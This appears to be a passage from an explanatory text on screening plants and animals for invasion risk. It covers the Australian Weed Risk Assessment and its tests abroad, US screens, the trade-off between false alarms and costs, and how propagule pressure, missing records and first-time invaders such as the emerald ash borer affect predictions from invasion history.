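The WRA has 49 questions in three groups. The first covers where the plant grows, which climates suit it and whether it is a weed elsewhere. The second covers undesirable attributes such as thorns or toxicity, and the third covers reproduction, dispersal and persistence. Most answers are yes, no or don't know, and an assessor should be able to find them in published sources within a day.

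Each answer scores from −3 to +5 points. A total below 1 means "accept", a total from 1 to 6 means "evaluate further", and a total above 6 means "reject". Grasses, nitrogen-fixing woody plants and water plants get extra points (five for water plants) because these groups contain unusually many invaders.

Suppose the official in Honolulu could have used this form for miconia in 1980. The facts already given about the tree answer nine of the questions.

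| Question | Answer for miconia | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Has it naturalised outside its native range? | Yes, on Tahiti | 2 |
| Is it a weed of natural vegetation elsewhere? | Yes, on Tahiti | 4 |
| Does it form dense thickets? | Yes, on Tahiti | 1 |
| Does it tolerate shade? | Yes, as a seedling | 1 |
| Does it produce viable seed? | Yes | 1 |
| Can it fertilise itself? | Yes | 1 |
| Do people spread it on purpose? | Yes, as an ornamental | 1 |
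| Do birds spread it? | Yes | 1 |
| Does the wind spread it? | No | −1 |
| Total | | 11 |

Miconia scores 11 points, well above the cut-off for rejection, and six of those points come directly from two answers about its record on Tahiti. The WRA gives fewer points for a bad record if the new country's climate doesn't suit the plant, but in this case the climate matches.

A seventh point, for forming dense thickets, also comes from the record. The question seems to describe a trait, but the botanist who knew miconia in tropical America had never seen it form thickets there. In 1961, before anyone had noticed the thickets on Tahiti, the same form would have given the tree 4 points and the verdict "evaluate further". The other 40 questions would change both totals, but a difference of seven points is as large as the gap between the highest score the WRA accepts, 0, and the lowest it rejects,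 7.

### Setting the cut-offs

The system's developers chose the cut-offs by scoring 370 species that already grew in Australia. Botanists, ecologists and agronomists scored plants they knew. Twelve scientists then rated how weedy the plants were, with at least two rating each species. By these ratings, 139 species were serious weeds, 147 were minor weeds and 84 were non-weeds.

The scores of serious weeds and non-weeds overlapped, so no single cut-off could separate them, and the developers used two. They set the lower one so that the WRA accepted none of the serious weeds, and the upper one so that it rejected fewer than 10% of the non-weeds. With these settings, it rejected 7% of non-weeds and left 29% of all species for further evaluation. Also rejecting plants that scored exactly 6 would have reduced the share left for further evaluation to 22%, but raised the share of non-weeds rejected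 to 15%.

This is a good result, but the developers tested the cut-offs on the same species they had used to choose them. More than three-quarters of those species were weeds of some kind, whereas most plants that importers propose would probably never cause trouble.

The developers also calculated how closely each part of the score agreed with the scientists' ratings. The geography questions, which cover both climate and weediness elsewhere, had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, compared with 0.50 for reproduction, dispersal and persistence, and 0.44 for undesirable attributes. All the questions together reached 0.69. Squaring the correlations shows that the geography questions alone account for about 38% of the variation in the ratings, and that adding all the others raises this only to about 48%.

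A screen need not treat a bad record as decisive. The WRA's developers compared it with an older Australian system that was much stricter about plants known to be weeds elsewhere. Both kept out every serious weed, but the older system rejected 26% of the non-weeds. Its designer had defended the strictness as a precaution, reasoning that a plant that has naturalised widely could well do so in Australia too.

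### Tests in other countries

The WRA's cut-offs came from Australian plants, so tests in other countries are better evidence of how well it works. For these tests, researchers usually replace only the few questions that mention Australian conditions. In *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (2008), Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues compared its accuracy across six regions. On average, the WRA rejected 90% of major invaders. It accepted 70% of non-invaders, wrongly rejected 10%, and left the other 20% for further evaluation.

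These averages include the effect of a second, shorter set of questions, which researchers working in Hawaii and other Pacific islands developed for plants with middling scores. The questions for trees, shrubs and vines cover shade tolerance, density of growth, dispersal and lifespan. Those for herbs cover whether the plant is a weed of farmland, whether grazing animals eat it and how densely it grows. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that these questions cut the share of species left for further evaluation from 27% to 10%.

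Gordon's group ran one of the tests itself, on 158 Florida plants from 52 families, and reported the results in *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (2008). The group set accuracy targets beforehand, and the WRA met all of them with the second set of questions.

The WRA performed less well in Canada. Researchers there tested it on 152 plants that had been in the country for at least 50 years, and had a panel of experts rate the plants' weediness separately. The system rejected all the major weeds and 86% of the minor ones, but also 44% of the plants that had never become weeds. One possible reason is that a plant can have a record of invading mild countries but be unable to survive a Canadian winter, although the questions on climate are supposed to allow for this. The score ranked weeds above harmless plants almost as well as it had elsewhere,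 so part of the problem may be that a cut-off of 6 is too low for Canada.

*Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* finds that the Florida test and others differed in the proportion of invaders they used and in how much evidence they required to answer a question. It also reports that applying some of these variations to the Florida plants changed overall accuracy little.

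### Water plants and a single question

The WRA has done worst on water plants. Researchers in the United States applied it to 149 foreign freshwater species, none of which its developers had used to build it. They classed 33 as major invaders, which do ecological damage in the country, and 32 as minor invaders, which have naturalised there without becoming known as invasive. The other 84 were in international trade but had never escaped from cultivation in the United States.

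As designed, the WRA rejected every major invader, but it also rejected 83% of the non-invaders and accepted only one. The five extra points it gave water plants were an obvious possible cause. Removing them cut rejections of non-invaders by more than half, but the WRA then left 57% of the non-invaders for further evaluation and still accepted very few. The researchers also tried replacing the whole form with one question: had the species naturalised anywhere outside its native range, not counting the United States?

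| Rule | Major invaders rejected | Non-invaders rejected | Non-invaders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRA as designed | 100% | 83% | 1% |
| WRA without the five points | 94% | 35% | 8% |
| Reject if naturalised elsewhere | 94% | 16% | 84% |

At the standard cut-offs, the single question is clearly better than the form with 49. But this comparison overstates its advantage, because the WRA's scores still separated the groups well. An invader of either kind outscored a non-invader 90% of the time, about as often as among land plants. The standard cut-offs were too low for aquatic plants. Accepting scores below 16 and rejecting scores above 19 separated the groups much better, and left only 14% of species for further evaluation. With these cut-offs the WRA recognised non-invaders more reliably than it does on land, but it missed more of the major invaders. The researchers had chosen the new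 cut-offs to suit these 149 plants, and they advised testing more species before anyone adopted them.

A fairer comparison is how often each method ranks a pair of species correctly, counting a tie as half right. When major and minor invaders both count as invaders, the single question is right about 87% of the time and the full score 90%. When only major invaders count, the full score is still right 88% of the time, but the single question drops to about 79%, because 87% of the minor invaders had also naturalised in some other country. The single question is fairly good for identifying plants that will escape from a garden pond, but it can't be used to identify which of them will go on to do damage, and the other questions do help with that.

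Some of the question's false alarms may later prove correct. *Typha orientalis*, a bulrush, has aggressively colonised parts of Western Australia where it is not native, but shows no sign of invading the United States. The researchers found no record of it in the country before 1986 and recommended watching it. *Limnocharis flava* is also a major invader elsewhere, but has been in the United States for more than 80 years without invading, so it is more likely to remain a false alarm.

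### American screens for plants and animals

The US Department of Agriculture built its own screen, which gives separate ratings for a plant's ability to spread and the harm it could do. In USDA APHIS's *Guidelines for the USDA-APHIS-PPQ Weed Risk Assessment Process* (2019), 23 questions on establishment and spread give a score from −25 to 32, and 18 questions on impact give a score from 1.0 to 5.1. The answers that best predicted invasion among plants with known outcomes carry the most weight.

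A statistical model called logistic regression then converts the two scores into probabilities that the plant will be a non-invader, a minor invader or a major invader. The verdict is "low risk", "evaluate further" or "high risk". The agency expects plants rated "evaluate further" to naturalise without spreading widely or causing widespread harm, so that verdict is a forecast as well as a sign that more work is needed.

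Another 36 questions concern climate. Analysts use them to map where in the United States the plant could live, then use the map to answer three of the questions about establishment. Twelve more are about how the plant might enter the country.

The American screen also reports uncertainty more fully than the WRA. The analyst rates the uncertainty of every answer on a five-step scale from negligible to maximum, and a computer simulation then estimates how much the risk scores could change if uncertain answers were wrong. Two plants can have the same score even though one result is much less certain, for example because one plant is a well-studied crop weed and botanists have barely described the other.

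USDA APHIS leaves the decision on whether to admit a plant to risk managers, who consider other information along with the screen's result. One of the main uses of the screen is to find candidates for the list of Federal Noxious Weeds, which are barred from the country or restricted by law. This is the opposite of Australia's approach, because a plant is assessed for the list only if somebody has a reason to assess it. However, the United States also has a separate category for plants that may not enter until an analyst has assessed them.

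The US Fish and Wildlife Service screens animals with a rapid method that uses just two predictors, climate match and history of invasiveness. This makes it possible to assess many species quickly, but an error in either predictor matters more. Climate matches can be badly wrong, as the dispute over the Burmese python showed. In a system like the WRA, other questions can partly make up for such an error. An animal that nobody has ever moved has no history of invasiveness to check, which leaves a rapid screen with only the climate match.

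### Whether screening is worth the false alarms

Invaders are rare among introduced plants, so even a good screen rejects many harmless ones. Lonsdale (2010) points out that doctors and seismologists faced this problem long before invasion ecologists did.

The Australian Department of Agriculture counts close to 29,000 introduced plant species in Australia, of which about 3,300 have naturalised. States and territories have declared about 500 of these noxious. The table shows what would have happened if the WRA had screened all of the roughly 29,000 species before they arrived. It assumes that the WRA rejects 90% of noxious plants, 60% of other naturalised plants and 10% of the rest, about the rates researchers have found in tests.

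| Group | Species | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Noxious | 500 | 450 |
| Naturalised but not noxious | 2,800 | 1,680 |
| Not naturalised | 25,700 | 2,570 |
| Total | 29,000 | 4,700 |

Fewer than one in ten of the rejected plants would have been noxious, so a verdict of "reject" is usually wrong if it is taken to mean that the plant will become a serious weed. But nearly half of them would have naturalised, and some naturalised plants do damage without ever being listed as noxious.

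Whether screening is worthwhile depends on money as well as error rates. The department cites an estimate that naturalised plants cost Australian agriculture more than $4 billion a year. Divided equally among 3,300 species, that is about $1.2 million each. At that rate, keeping out the 2,130 naturalised plants in the table would save about $2.6 billion a year, or $550,000 for each of the 4,700 plants that the WRA rejected. Screening would lose money only if the average rejected plant were worth more than $550,000 a year to the country, and few new garden shrubs would be worth that much.

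The calculation is crude, with errors in both directions. It leaves out damage to native ecosystems and the cost of the assessments. A few weeds probably cause most of the losses, so the result depends heavily on whether the screen catches them. The 29,000 species also include crops and pasture plants, some worth far more than $550,000 a year, and plants that arrived by accident, which no official could have refused. This last group is a minority of the naturalised plants, 67% of which were brought to Australia for ornament or agriculture, according to a count Lonsdale cites.

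An importer loses the sale of a refused plant immediately, while the weed it might have become could take decades to do any damage. Discounting future losses therefore makes screening worth less than the annual figures suggest. Even so, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture, a 2007 cost-benefit analysis by Keller, Lodge and Finnoff found that the WRA produced considerable net benefits for Australia within a decade. This is good evidence that screening can pay despite its false alarms.

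The economic case for screening is weaker when the cut-offs are badly placed. American water-garden sales reached $1.56 billion in 2003, while the country spent about $100 million a year in the 1990s controlling invasive water plants. These figures don't measure net benefit, because control spending leaves out the damage that remains and buyers can often replace a refused plant with another. But a system that rejects 83% of harmless water plants blocks a lot of trade for very little extra protection, since asking only whether a plant has naturalised elsewhere stops nearly as many major invaders.

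Screens are also more likely to reject useful plants. In the original Australian test, the WRA rejected 26% of the species that scientists considered useful, compared with 7% of the non-weeds. Nearly half of those useful species were also weeds. Some of the traits that make a pasture grass attractive to farmers, such as fast growth, heavy seeding and the ability to survive grazing, also make it hard to remove from a nature reserve.

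### Assessors who already know the answer

In these tests, the people scoring the plants may already have known which ones had become invasive. To guard against this, the WRA's developers told assessors to treat each plant as though it had not yet reached Australia. Under this rule, a serious Australian weed could earn points for weediness only from its behaviour in other countries.

That instruction is hard to follow. For the plants that Australian governments had already declared noxious, the developers took their information from a handbook called *Noxious Weeds of Australia*. Much of the information in such a book on seed output, thickets or resistance to herbicides comes from people who tried to control the plant in Australia, so it would not have been available to an official deciding whether to let the plant in.

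Botanists also study a plant more closely once it becomes a problem. In the test on water plants, the researchers could answer an average of 32 of the 49 questions, and as few as 25 for some species. An unanswered question adds no points, so if nobody has checked whether an obscure pond plant can regrow from fragments, it scores lower than an equally dangerous plant that was studied because it was blocking a canal.

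The outcomes the scores are meant to predict are also partly matters of opinion. NZSM Online, a New Zealand science magazine, describes a trial there in which the WRA accepted 64% of non-weeds and left 27% of species for further evaluation. The experts who rated the plants disagreed considerably about how weedy they were, largely because they disagreed about how useful the plants were. A beekeeper and a park ranger, for example, may give the same flowering shrub opposite ratings. The WRA score doesn't depend on whether a plant is useful, which makes it more consistent than the experts' ratings, but a test can only compare it with those ratings.

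It is hard to judge the system's accuracy from border records. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the assessments of plants proposed for import or already held by genetic resource centres in Australia. Such data show which plants the WRA rejects but not how many rejections were mistakes, because nobody sees how a plant that was kept out would have behaved. Accepted plants could reveal the system's misses by becoming invasive, but even those that entered in 1998 have had less time to do so than miconia needed on Tahiti.

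A stricter test would give assessors only what botanists had published before each plant arrived. For miconia in Hawaii, the cutoff would be 1961, and the tree would score 4 points on the nine questions in the first table. An assessor who scores the tree for Hawaii today can follow the rules, ignore everything that happened in Hawaii and still count the invasion of Tahiti. The tree then gets 11 points, which counts as a correct rejection even though the official in Honolulu could not have made it.

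## Why a record is informative, and what distorts it

Two answers about Tahiti gave miconia six points on the WRA form, more than the other seven answers combined. That weighting makes sense because an earlier invasion tests the whole organism in a real landscape. The outcome on Tahiti reflected the joint effect of miconia's shade tolerance, self-fertilisation, berries and dense canopy, the island's rainfall, soil and birds, and any traits that nobody had thought to measure.

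An official who predicts from a list of traits has to work out their combined effect, and the list may leave out something important. For example, Rejmánek and Richardson's pine formula has no term for the animals that carry the stone pine's heavy seeds. A record of stone pines spreading in one country would already reflect the animals' effect.

But the first trial succeeded partly because of local conditions. Miconia is shade-tolerant on every island it reaches, though a new island may lack Tahiti's rainfall. One trial predicts the next only to the extent that the species brings the causes of its success with it or the new place also has them.

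### What one earlier success is worth

A short formula makes this exact. Suppose people introduce the same set of species to two regions, and a share *m* of them succeeds in each. Let *r* be the correlation between a species' two outcomes. It is 0 if the first outcome reveals nothing about the second, and 1 if every species either succeeds in both regions or fails in both. The share of species that succeed twice is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *m*² is the share expected by chance. Dividing by *m*, the share that succeeded the first time, gives

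chance of success after one success = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*.

The same reasoning for species that failed the first time gives

chance of success after one failure = *m*(1 − *r*).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 species (10%) succeed in each of two regions. If *r* is one third, 40 of the 100 species that succeed in the first region also succeed in the second, along with 60 of the 900 that fail in the first. The table compares this with other values of *r*, all chosen for illustration.

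| Correlation | Chance after one success | Chance after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 9.8% |
| One third | 40% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

A single past success barely changes the predicted chance of invasion if the correlation is 0.02, but quadruples it if the correlation is one third. Reichard and Hamilton's data on woody plants suggest that the higher value is plausible. If 10% of the plants an official assesses would invade, their counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between invading elsewhere and invading North America. The comparison is loose because their record covers invasions anywhere in the world, while the formula assumes a single earlier introduction.

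A failure changes the estimate much less than a success does, because most species fail. This does not hold for mammals and birds, because about half or more of them establish. With *m* at 50% and *r* at one third, one success raises the estimate to 67% and one failure lowers it to 33%.

Many species have been through more than one trial. Suppose each species has its own underlying success rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After *s* successes in *n* introductions, the chance of success in the next one is

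(*km* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*), where *k* = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

Two species that both count as "established elsewhere" can have very different chances of success. With *m* at 10% and *r* at one third, *k* is 2. Three successes in three introductions then give a chance of 3.2/5, or 64%. One success in 11 gives 1.2/13, or about 9%, slightly below the 10% for a species that nobody has ever moved.

### How many individuals people released

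The correlation in the formula could come from the way people treat the species rather than from its biology. The most obvious candidate is propagule pressure. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled 96 estimates from 56 studies of how propagule pressure affects establishment. The average effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44, and they found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

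The clearest evidence comes from 11 of these studies, in which researchers founded many separate populations of different sizes and counted how many of the populations survived. Every tenfold increase in the number of founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (plausible range 7 to 18.5). For example, if 10 animals have a 20% chance of establishing, 100 have a chance of about 74%. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 individuals. Releasing thousands added little because the chance was already close to its maximum.

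Cassey and colleagues found no weaker effect in historical records than in experiments, though they had expected one because old records contain mistakes. The result also did not depend on New Zealand, where settlers' societies released birds and mammals and left unusually good records. The effect there was somewhat larger than average, but by no more than chance would explain.

This evidence is limited for plants and for later stages of invasion. All the experiments in the founder analysis used animals. Across the full set of studies, the effect was smaller for plants, perhaps because many successful alien plants can reproduce without a mate. Cassey and colleagues left out studies of later spread. Colautti and colleagues counted 15 comparisons for propagule pressure, but only three concerned abundance or harm, and two of those were positive.

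Still, an effect this large could produce an impressive record even if species did not differ in their ability to colonise. Suppose 1,000 species are equally good colonisers, each with a 2% chance of establishing from a release of the usual size. People everywhere prefer 200 of them and release about 30 times as many individuals of each. At the rate found in the experiments, this raises the chance for those 200 species to about 42%, and the average over all 1,000 to 10%.

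In any one country, 84 of the popular species and 16 of the others establish. About 36 of those 100 will also establish in the next country. A single earlier success therefore raises a species' chance of establishing from 10% to 36%, nearly as much as a correlation of one third did, although no species is a better coloniser than any other. Statisticians call such a predictor confounded, because a third factor, here popularity, affects both the record and the outcome.

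### The same species, moved again and again

This can only happen if people in different countries favour the same species, and they often do. Colautti and colleagues point out that the birds that have invaded around the world tend to come from just seven of about 204 families, including ducks and geese, pheasants, and birds that live alongside people. They also cite Richardson's suggestion that the invasive pines tend to be the ones foresters have planted most widely and for longest. If so, the pines' record of invasion partly reflects how much foresters planted them.

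Accidental introductions are selective too. About 85% of the alien species established in the Great Lakes arrived unintentionally, mainly in ships' ballast water, and most of these introductions came from a few regions of the world. An animal has to get into a ballast tank at a port in one of those regions and survive the crossing before its ability to live in a lake matters.

Colautti and colleagues call false patterns that arise because people deliver some species more than others "propagule bias". In their hypothetical example, every introduced species has the same 15% chance of establishing, but the established species still differ from the native ones because importers preferred certain kinds. A researcher who compared the two groups would find "traits of successful invaders" that had nothing to do with success. In 2004, Cassey and others found a real case in parrots, where the traits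 that seemed to matter changed with the group of species used for comparison.

Colautti and colleagues list "invasive elsewhere" twice among the predictors they consider open to this bias, once for accidental transport and once for spread with human help. A weed that is common around a busy port will get into more cargo than a rare one. The first invasion then helps cause the second by supplying more seeds, so the record is a sound warning even though it is weak evidence about the plant's biology.

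Cause and effect can also be reversed. People may plant some species more because they establish easily, as with a shrub that is popular with gardeners because it grows easily. Colautti and colleagues give two reasons to think that the number of organisms introduced matters in its own right. First, invasions also correlate with measures of accidental arrival, where nobody chose the species for their vigour. For instance, nature reserves with more visitors have more alien species. Second, when researchers release insects for pest control and set the numbers themselves, larger releases succeed more often.

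That is convincing evidence that release numbers affect establishment, but it doesn't show how much of a record's predictive value comes from them. Some of that value almost certainly comes from the species. Colautti and colleagues cite studies that still linked species' characteristics to success after using equal numbers of individuals or adjusting statistically for introduction effort. In the meta-analysis, the effect of propagule pressure was also weaker in models that included other predictors. Cassey and colleagues think release numbers may partly stand in for characteristics such as how many young an animal has each year, though they note that adding correlated predictors tends to shrink any single predictor's effect. A direct test would be to release equal numbers of individuals from species with good and bad records and see whether the records still predicted the outcome.

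### Reading a record with the numbers beside it

An official who knows how many individuals people released can correct for part of this. Suppose some species are strong colonisers, with a 20% chance of establishing from 10 individuals, and others are weak, with a 2% chance. The table applies the elevenfold rule to both. Its last column shows how much each result multiplies the odds that a species is a strong coloniser.

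| Result of an earlier introduction | Strong coloniser | Weak coloniser | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established from 10 individuals | 20% | 2% | × 10 |
| Established from 100 individuals | 74% | 18% | × 4 |
| Failed from 10 individuals | 80% | 98% | × 0.8 |
| Failed from 100 individuals | 26% | 82% | × 0.3 |

If a species establishes itself after a small release, that is strong evidence that it is a good coloniser. Failure after a small release is very weak evidence that it is a poor one, because nearly all species fail at that size. With a large release, failure is more informative and success less so. A screening form that gives two points for "naturalised elsewhere", whatever the size of the release, doesn't account for these differences.

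Nobody counted most of the releases, and Cassey and colleagues say the numbers cannot be estimated in retrospect. Researchers use substitutes, such as how many nineteenth-century plant catalogues listed a species or how common a bird is in Taiwan's markets. These worked as well as direct counts in the meta-analysis, so an official could learn something from old sales lists even where no release records exist.

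### Failures that nobody wrote down

The formulas also assume the record is complete. If a species has one recorded success and no recorded failures, the illustration above gives it a 40% chance in the next region. If people had also released it in ten other places, where it died out unnoticed, the right figure would be 9%. Unrecorded failures make widely traded species look more dangerous than they are, because they have had the most chances to fail unnoticed.

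Missing reports of success have the opposite effect. *A nature-positive future with biological invasions* (McGeoch, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a worldwide dataset on more than 23,000 introduced species of environmental concern. More than half are recorded in only one country. The data show an ecological impact in only 16% of 101,000 pairings of a species with a country. Some of the other 84% are probably harmless populations, and others are populations no ecologist has examined. A screening form can't distinguish between them, so a plant that has done damage in a country with few botanists may have no record of harm.

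Reports from different countries may also influence one another. A botanist who knows that a shrub is invasive abroad is more likely to look for it, and perhaps to call a modest population invasive. The record would then seem to have predicted the invasion when it had partly caused the label, and the measured correlation would rise without any change in how the plants behave.

### When a confounded record stops working

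None of this matters to an official as long as the hidden causes stay the same. If gardeners in Tahiti, Hawaii and New Caledonia all like large purple leaves, a plant that escaped on one island because people planted it everywhere will probably escape on the next for the same reason. The popular species in the illustration do establish more often, so an official who refused them would prevent invasions, even though she would be wrong about why those species establish.

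Her predictions would fail if the release numbers changed. If a new rule limited importers of all 1,000 species to small releases, every species would have a 2% chance, and the record would predict nothing, even though it was accurate and the plants hadn't changed. An increase in releases would be more dangerous. If one of the 800 neglected species became popular and people released 30 times as many, its chance would rise from 2% to 42% while its record still looked harmless.

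Colautti and colleagues raise this worry about statistical models of invasion in general. A model may reflect little more than where a country's imports used to come from, and it could fail when trade with a new partner grows. They also warn that acting on a prediction can make it wrong. If a species' chance of establishing depends partly on how many individuals arrive, then clearing it as harmless can increase imports and so help it to invade when it otherwise would not have.

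A biological cause may also stop working in a new country, which may lack the right pollinator or have harder winters. But a plant's ability to fertilise itself changes more slowly than garden fashions or shipping routes. Officials therefore have a practical reason to find out why a species succeeded, even when the record alone has predicted well so far. If a species established from a handful of plants in several countries, limiting imports will reduce the risk only slightly, but a species that needed decades of mass planting may be safe in small numbers. Cassey and colleagues advise keeping releases in single figures, and preferably at zero, whatever else is known about the species.

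### Does a species have a record at all?

Some ecologists object to treating invasiveness as a property of a species. Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024), in *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon*, argue that natural selection acts on differences between individuals, so each introduced population adapts to its own surroundings and has its own history. Populations also start with different founders and therefore different genes. No species is invasive everywhere, and banning a species across a whole continent means treating all its populations as if they behaved alike.

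To test this, Haubrock and colleagues used a database of 1,816 time series of freshwater invertebrates from 22 European countries. They focused on the six alien species that appeared most often, including the zebra mussel, the killer shrimp and the New Zealand mud snail. They estimated how quickly each species' spread slowed in each country, and how its numbers changed at individual sites.

The slowdown varied widely within species. The bladder snail's spread slowed gradually in the United Kingdom but very steeply in Greece. Trends in numbers also differed, but most were too weak to interpret. Of 228 trends, 12 were significantly upward and 8 significantly downward, while chance alone would produce about 11 significant trends. The researchers say that sampling error may explain some of the differences.

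They then compared the trends with scores from a 55-question screening form for aquatic species. The mud snail scored 29, well into the high-risk range, in Denmark, France and Luxembourg. Yet its numbers were falling at the Danish sites and rising at the French and Luxembourg ones. This supports the view that a manager can't tell from a species' score which populations are growing. But the number of sites the snail occupied was increasing in six of the eight countries studied, including these three. The species was fairly consistent in its spread, which Haubrock and colleagues consider the proper measure of invasiveness.

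The choice of species limits the study more seriously. All six were already common in Europe, and researchers would also need data on failed introductions to estimate *r*.

McGeoch and colleagues also prefer to call populations, rather than species, invasive, at least for managing a landscape. The Argentine ant, one of the best-studied invaders, strongly affects other animals in some places and has little or no detectable effect in others. They add that harmless populations of an introduced species usually outnumber harmful ones. But their argument concerns established species, and they still consider it essential to prevent new introductions.

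A species' record can be useful even when its populations differ. If the average success rate is 10% and the correlation between a species' outcomes in different regions is one third, a species that has succeeded once will still fail in the next region 60% of the time. A manager could rightly call that species unpredictable, while a border official could rightly say it poses four times the average risk. The manager, unlike the official, can also go and look at the population.

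Haubrock and colleagues accept much of this. They treat prevention as an exception to their criticism and list broad risk assessment and initial screening among the uses of species-level information. They also acknowledge that following individual populations costs far more, and that their approach is hard to apply to species with no invasion history. Their argument is strongest as advice about what to do after a species has arrived.

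Keeping a separate record for each population can improve a border check when the official knows which population a shipment comes from. Flowering rush, a water plant that has spread around the Great Lakes, has two forms that differ in their number of chromosome sets. The form with three sets is more widespread and has larger flowers, but it produces very few viable seeds compared with the form with two. Colautti and colleagues think that the larger flowers are associated with greater introduction effort and probably don't explain the plant's success. A single record for the species would hide the difference between the forms, but separate records would make the form with larger flowers look like the better invader, even though its wider distribution may be due more to people's preference for large flowers.

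## Species with no record, and predicting harm as well as spread

Corrections for release size or unrecorded failures help only if a species has a record to correct. A blank record can mean that people introduced the species somewhere and it failed, or that nobody has ever moved it, and only the first is evidence of low risk. With the earlier illustrative values (10% average success and a correlation of one third), a species that has failed once has a 6.7% chance of succeeding in the next region, and one that has failed ten times has about a 2% chance. A species that nobody has moved still has the average chance of 10%.

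An official who asks only whether a species has invaded elsewhere gets the answer "no" in all three cases. The lack of earlier invasions lowered oriental bittersweet's score in Reichard and Hamilton's model. The model could not distinguish a vine that had failed abroad from one that people had rarely introduced there.

### How often a new alien is a first-timer

In *Global rise in emerging alien species*, Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2018) measured how often newly established species have no earlier record anywhere. They compiled the year each established alien species was first detected in each region, usually a country or an island. Their database has 45,984 first records, covering 16,019 species from 1500 to 2005. They then picked out each species' earliest record as an alien anywhere in the world.

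A quarter of all first records between 2000 and 2005 were of species that had never been recorded as established outside their native range. The share was about one in two for molluscs, one in three for plants and crustaceans, one in four for fishes, mammals and insects, and one in 16 for birds. Even a perfect search of past introductions would have found no earlier establishment for these species. The database doesn't measure damage, so the share of such species among harmful ones could be higher or lower.

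Debuts should become rarer over time. If 1,000 species could ever become alien and 600 already have, a species drawn at random from the 1,000 has a 40% chance of being a debut, and that chance falls with each new one. Seebens and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the records. With a fixed pool of potential alien species, the model reproduced the general decline in the share of debuts but not the much weaker decline for plants and mammals. To match that, they had to let the pool grow, especially during the 20th century.

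Seebens and colleagues think the pool grew because trade reached new regions and environments changed. Until about 1900, for instance, most introduced birds came from Europe and its colonies, while the later pet trade drew on species living near its own hubs. They estimate that the share of all species that could become alien somewhere ranges from 1% for molluscs to 16% for mammals. These estimates depend on the model, so they are less certain than the count of debuts. They conclude that risk assessment needs to rely less on invasion history.

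The count also has a weakness, because it can include species that had already established elsewhere unnoticed. If a snail established undetected in central Africa in 1980 and was found in France in 2003, it would be counted as a first-time invader. The true share of first-time invaders is therefore probably below a quarter, and the figure for molluscs may be the most inflated because fewer people look for them. Seebens and colleagues adjusted for changes in recording effort over time and found similar patterns, but they acknowledge that uneven effort between regions could still affect the results.

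*Biological invasions: a global assessment of geographic distributions* (Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) finds that the number of alien species is rising in every group and region, often at an accelerating rate. It also says that every list of alien species is probably incomplete. The rising total doesn't show whether the share of first-time invaders has changed since 2005, because it also includes species that had already invaded elsewhere.

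### A minor pest at home

The emerald ash borer is a beetle from East Asia whose larvae feed under the bark of ash trees. In China it usually does only minor damage to native ashes and mostly attacks trees that are already weak or dying, according to *Preimaginal Stages of the Emerald Ash Borer*. In 2002 people found it in Detroit and nearby Windsor, Canada. It had probably been there for at least a decade, according to *Multi-model assessments to characterize occurrences of emerald ash borer*.

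The beetle has since killed hundreds of millions of ash trees in North America, according to an estimate in *Record of the Emerald Ash Borer (Agrilus planipennis) in Ukraine is Confirmed*. *Preimaginal Stages* cites a forecast that American towns and cities would have to treat or replace 17 million ash trees between 2009 and 2019, at a cost of about $10.7 billion.

An official who looked up the beetle in 1985 would have found no invasions abroad and little damage to native trees at home. The useful evidence was in China, where people had planted American ashes. *The Biology and Ecology of the Emerald Ash Borer* reports that the beetle severely infested white ash, an American species, in the north-east of the country in the 1960s, about three decades before it left Asia. Decades after that infestation, it nearly eliminated many coastal plantings of velvet ash, another American species, around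 Tianjin, according to *Biology and Behavior of Spathius agrili*. To use the white ash evidence, the official would have had to look up the beetle's effect on American ash rather than on ash native to Asia.

The usual explanation is that Asian ashes evolved alongside the beetle and can resist it, while American ashes had never been exposed to it. In 2002, the year people found the beetle in Detroit, the National Research Council committee warned that some insects and plant diseases do so little visible damage in their native range that people ignore them, even though they could do substantial damage to related plants in North America.

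*Predicting the impacts of an introduced species from its invasion history* (Ricciardi, 2003) lists chestnut blight, Dutch elm disease, white pine blister rust and the gypsy moths as pests that seemed harmless or unimportant in their native ranges. A parasite that does no harm to crayfish in North America also wiped out most native crayfish populations in Europe after people introduced it there.

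The ash borer had already reached some places before it had a record as an invader. It was in Moscow in the 1990s, before anyone noticed it in Detroit. It has since spread to Ukraine and Slovakia, even though officials now know the harm it can do. *First Detection and Delimiting Survey of the Emerald Ash Borer* attributes distant outbreaks mainly to infested firewood, logs and wooden packaging, which are much harder to control than a garden plant that an importer has to declare by name.

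### Substitutes for a record

Officials can sometimes use the record of a similar species. When Ricciardi wrote, the golden mussel, an Asian freshwater species, was invading South America. Its history of invasion in Hong Kong and Japan was short and poorly studied, but it lives much like the zebra mussel, which had invaded many lakes in Europe and North America. Both attach to hard surfaces in dense clusters. Early studies in South America suggested that the golden mussel's effects were nearly identical to the zebra mussel's, including harm to native mussels and blocked pipes in waterworks and power stations.

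The two mussels belong to different families, so they share mainly a way of life. Close relatives can be a misleading guide to how a species will invade. The round goby and the related tubenose goby both reached the Great Lakes around 1990. The round goby spread through several of the lakes as local populations of native bottom-dwelling fishes declined, while the tubenose goby's populations were still small and isolated more than ten years later. Brown trout have helped to eliminate native fishes in several parts of the world, but the Atlantic salmon, from the same genus, is a poor coloniser. Ricciardi thought that ecologists still needed a proper statistical test of how well one species' record predicts another's effects.

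The size of a species' native range is also available before anyone moves the species, and it was the best predictor for European plants in New Brunswick. The National Research Council committee called the New Brunswick result disheartening because it means the species most likely to travel are also the best able to tolerate new environments. Researchers can also use traits if they have already studied enough of the species' relatives, as with the pines and the disease-carrying mosquitoes.

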